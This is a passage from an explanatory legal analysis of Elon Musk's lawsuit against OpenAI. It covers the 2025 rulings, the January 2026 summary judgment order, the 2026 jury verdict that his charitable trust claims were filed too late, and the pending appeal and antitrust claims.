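Some commentators went further. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), published two days after the reversal, treated OpenAI's polite wording as a tacit admission that the original plan was illegal. That is a guess about what happened in private, because "prompting" could mean anything from a suggestion to a threat to sue.

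The evidence that the order mattered is circumstantial. Two months after the ruling, and one month after the judge set a trial date, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. On 1 May, four days before the announcement, the judge had also allowed Musk's fraud and unjust enrichment claims to proceed. OpenAI's directors knew they would have to defend the restructuring before a judge who had written that stopping it would serve the public interest if there was a trust. Keeping the nonprofit in control would make the plan easier to defend. Michael Dorff had also predicted in March that a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to move quickly.

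But the attorneys general were the more urgent problem. OpenAI needed to satisfy them before SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025, while Musk's case would not go to trial until the following spring. The attorneys general also had authority that did not depend on the question the judge had called a toss-up. The reversal did not end Musk's lawsuit, if that was its purpose.

The attorneys general would therefore probably have forced the change without the order. Jennings's office says keeping the nonprofit in control was one of her aims from the start of her review, which began five months before the ruling, though it said so only after the deal was done. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have agreed to it as early as May without a trial date and a public campaign. The order may have contributed to that campaign, since some people who read it as a win for Musk discussed writing to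 the attorneys general.

OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence than any of this. In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk key planning documents about the restructuring. OpenAI had argued that the documents could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investments by Microsoft.

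## How the promised trial ended without an answer

The trial that Gonzalez Rogers had offered in March 2025 opened on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and she dismissed his claims the same day. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether his donations had created a charitable trust.

### The claims that fell away in 2025

The judge dismissed 13 of Musk's 26 claims against OpenAI in the March 2025 order and two later rulings, on 1 May and in August, according to a motion OpenAI filed on 17 October (OpenAI, 2025). The dismissed claims included breach of an express contract and both racketeering claims. Most of the rest were antitrust claims, which stayed on hold. Five claims about the donations survived: breach of charitable trust, breach of an implied contract, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep),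 fraud, and constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a special duty).

In the May ruling the judge used the phrase "toss-up" again, this time about whether Altman and Brockman had made Musk any legally binding promises. A toss-up had not been enough for an injunction in March, but it was enough to let the fraud claim proceed, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

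OpenAI countersued in April 2025 for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. It alleged that Musk had used lawsuits, social media and press statements to harm OpenAI and help xAI, and it called his $97.4 billion offer "a sham bid", according to Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. Musk asked the judge to dismiss or delay the counterclaims. In August she ruled that they could proceed, and in the same order she threw out Musk's rewritten claims without letting him try again, The American Bazaar reported. The counterclaims went into a second phase of the case with the antitrust claims, so the 2026 jury did not consider them.

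Musk gave up another claim in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment. He dropped the implied contract claim, which ended his attempt to prove a "Founding Agreement".

### The ruling of 15 January 2026

OpenAI's October motion asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing to decide at trial. On the trust claim, OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing and that his gifts had no specific purpose. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

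The judge had already accepted in March 2025 that a settlor could sue, so OpenAI's main new argument was about how Musk's money had reached it. Musk gave first through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund legally owns the gifts it receives. The donor can recommend where the money goes, but the fund does not have to agree. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up the money before OpenAI received it, and that the settlors, if there were any, were YC.org and the funds.

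The judge disagreed because Musk had kept the right to advise the funds and had used it, and the funds had sent the money where he asked. She thought OpenAI's rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

The trust claim depended on the purpose of Musk's gifts. Under the Restatement of Trusts, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said these supposed terms only repeated its founding documents, and that its tax filings had never reported a restricted gift. Gonzalez Rogers held that a purpose can be specific even when it matches the charity's mission, as when a donor gives a research hospital money for medical research. She left for trial the disputed question of whether Musk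 had attached the two terms.

The hospital comparison is imperfect because a gift for medical research stops the hospital from spending the money on a parking garage, while a condition that a nonprofit stay a nonprofit rules out hardly any ordinary spending. OpenAI had also pointed out that every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's founding documents, which might seem to make every donor a settlor who can sue. The judge's answer may be that most donors never attach their own terms, but then the claim depends heavily on proof that Musk did.

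The most striking new evidence was in private notes Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes were strong evidence for the fraud claim but weaker evidence of a trust, which depends mainly on what Musk intended when he donated. By November 2017, Musk had stopped his quarterly donations and was paying only for OpenAI's office space.

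Microsoft defeated two of the three claims against it, but not the claim that it had aided the breach. The judge cited a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing at the donors' intentions, but his guess supports Musk's account of them.

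The judge lowered her total for Musk's donations from $44 million to about $38 million. The new total included quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office space between September 2016 and September 2020. She did not explain the change, but the most likely reason is that in March 2025 she had little information beyond what Musk's side had told her. Fortune (2025) attributed a similar figure, $45 million, to his lawyer. By January 2026 the two sides had exchanged documents, and she could cite payment records. Musk had also given four Teslas, which OpenAI passed on to employees, but their value could not account for the $6 million difference.

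OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" after the ruling, and the judge sent the case to trial in late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

### The trial of April and May 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 April, the Friday before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. That left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Some reports count three, because the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also went to trial. The jury would therefore not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to Musk, the question Brockman's notes addressed most directly.

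The judge also split the trial into liability and remedies phases, after indicating earlier that she would not, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. An advisory jury would hear only the liability phase, and she could adopt or reject its verdict. She would decide any remedy herself.

Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. Musk asked for the money, which CBS News put at $150 billion, to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted Altman removed from the board and OpenAI stripped of its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

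Musk relied partly on text messages from 2015 to show that his gifts came with conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes an exchange in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to pay for something that might go in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told Musk he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

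This is better evidence than the 2015 and 2016 emails that the judge quoted in March 2025, because before Musk gave any money, he linked it to how OpenAI would be run. But he asked to discuss governance and did not set a term. Altman's later message described a plan and did not promise that OpenAI would keep the same structure forever.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, that he had never been specific enough to create a trust, and that he had left after failing to get control of the company. They also pointed out repeatedly that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth roughly $200 billion. That helps to answer the charge that Altman and Brockman had looted the charity, but it has little bearing on what Musk's donations were for. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructured OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over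 and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers kept most discussion of AI safety out of the trial. According to *The jury leaves us hanging* in Local News Matters, she barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher who testified as an expert, from using the word "extinction" because she thought it would be prejudicial. When jurors asked about safety, she would not let the lawyers respond. She said there might one day be a trial about whether AI had harmed humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also found it ironic that Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit competitor.

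The exclusion made sense, since a trust can exist whether or not AI is dangerous. But it may have weakened Musk's case. He said he had wanted a nonprofit because of the danger, so the jury heard less about why he might have made nonprofit status a condition of his gifts.

### Why the claims were too late

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. The trust claim was therefore too late if it arose before 5 August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim if it arose before 5 August 2022. He added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November 2024, so if the same three-year limit applied to the claim against Microsoft, the cut-off was 14 November 2021.

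The clock does not always start when the wrong happens. Under California's discovery rule, it can start later, when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. The dispute was therefore largely about what Musk knew, or should have found out, by August 2021. The judge had set out much of the evidence in January:

- **2017:** Musk began to suspect that he was being "swindled", as he later testified.
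- **August 2018:** Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary. Musk did not reply.
- **March 2019:** Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Days later, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- **September 2020:** Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

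Musk answered that OpenAI had changed by degrees and had told him very little. Altman assured him in March 2019 that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, which was over $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk's position was that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps, or that he at least did not know of it before then. (Law360 and FindLaw put his realization in 2022, when news of the deal was emerging.)

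In January, Gonzalez Rogers had found enough of a dispute about when Musk should have discovered the alleged wrongdoing to send his fraud and unjust enrichment claims to trial. OpenAI's motion had not argued that the trust claim was filed too late.

The 2020 posts seem the hardest part of this evidence for Musk to explain. He claimed to have donated on two conditions, one of which was that OpenAI be open source. Even if he did not yet know about the profit caps or the transfer of assets, he was complaining in public that OpenAI was no longer open, nearly a year before the cut-off for the trust claim.

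OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that the nonprofit had spent Musk's donations years before the cut-off, so even if he had attached conditions to the money, any misuse of it had happened too long ago.

In Law360's and Daily Journal's accounts of the trial, Musk's case was about conduct before OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025: the transfer of staff and intellectual property to the for-profit subsidiary, and the deals with Microsoft. His claims could therefore be too late even though the restructuring was recent. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure if he won, but neither outlet reports him arguing that the recapitalization was itself a new breach with its own deadline. Such a claim could hardly have missed the three-year deadline.

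Musk may have had good reasons not to challenge the recapitalization. His final complaint was dated 22 May 2025, five months before OpenAI closed the deal. The recapitalization was also harder to attack than the December 2024 plan, because it left the nonprofit in formal control and two attorneys general had let it go ahead. And Musk maintained that Altman and Brockman had already stolen the charity by 2023, which made it awkward to argue that they had breached the trust for the first time, or again, in 2025.

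When Musk asked for an injunction, he was trying to stop a conversion that had not happened yet, so suing too late was not an obvious objection. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had dropped that plan, and he was mostly suing over what the company had done years earlier.

### The verdict

The jury heard from more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. On 18 May it deliberated for less than two hours and returned a unanimous verdict. The verdict form had eight questions, but the jurors needed to answer only two, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They answered "yes" when asked whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim and whether it barred the unjust enrichment claim. The form then told them to skip the remaining questions, Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Those questions covered liability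 and two other defenses: that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed OpenAI, and that his own misconduct should prevent him from winning.

Several reports make the verdict sound broader than it was. MLex describes the jury as finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had not breached a trust, but the jurors did not answer that question. Daily Journal says they found for Microsoft because of the deadline. They never reached the claim against Microsoft, which failed because it depended on the trust claim. FindLaw says they concluded that Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. A "yes" on the form does not show that, because they might have picked a date in early 2021 or thought only that Musk should have known.

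The verdict arrived while Gonzalez Rogers was hearing the remedies phase without the jury. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted. The judge dismissed the claims from the bench and said a short written ruling would follow. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She added that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

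Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He wrote that anyone following the case knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, replied that the decision was "a substantive one", because Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt also said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts".

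Both of them claimed more than the verdict established. Nobody ruled that Altman and Brockman had stolen anything, and the jurors gave no view on why Musk had waited or whether his account of OpenAI's founding was true. Savitt was right that a deadline is more than a formality, because it protects people from having to defend themselves over old events. Much of this trial was about what four men had said to each other in 2015 and 2017.

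### The case in December 2026

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported eight days later that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. It is unclear whether they have filed it. A plaintiff in federal court can normally appeal only after the judge has resolved every claim, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal before those were resolved.

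Molo said there were strong grounds for an appeal. Musk's public reason for appealing was that the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", which does not address the deadline. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* reported that experts thought his chances were limited because appeals courts defer to a jury on factual questions such as when a claim arose. The jury was only advisory, but appeals courts also defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers had said she agreed with the verdict. Musk would probably do better to show that she had made a legal error, for example in how she explained the discovery rule to the jury. Even if he succeeded, the most likely result would be another trial on the trust claim, since no court has yet decided it.

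The rest of the lawsuit is still pending. Around 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, as mediator, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The talks cover the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". They could also cover the trust claim if Gonzalez Rogers has not entered a separate final judgment on it.

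Later that month Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the stayed antitrust claims. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's skepticism and Microsoft's defense at the trial. These claims concern competition between AI companies, so even a win for Musk would not settle what his donations to OpenAI were for.
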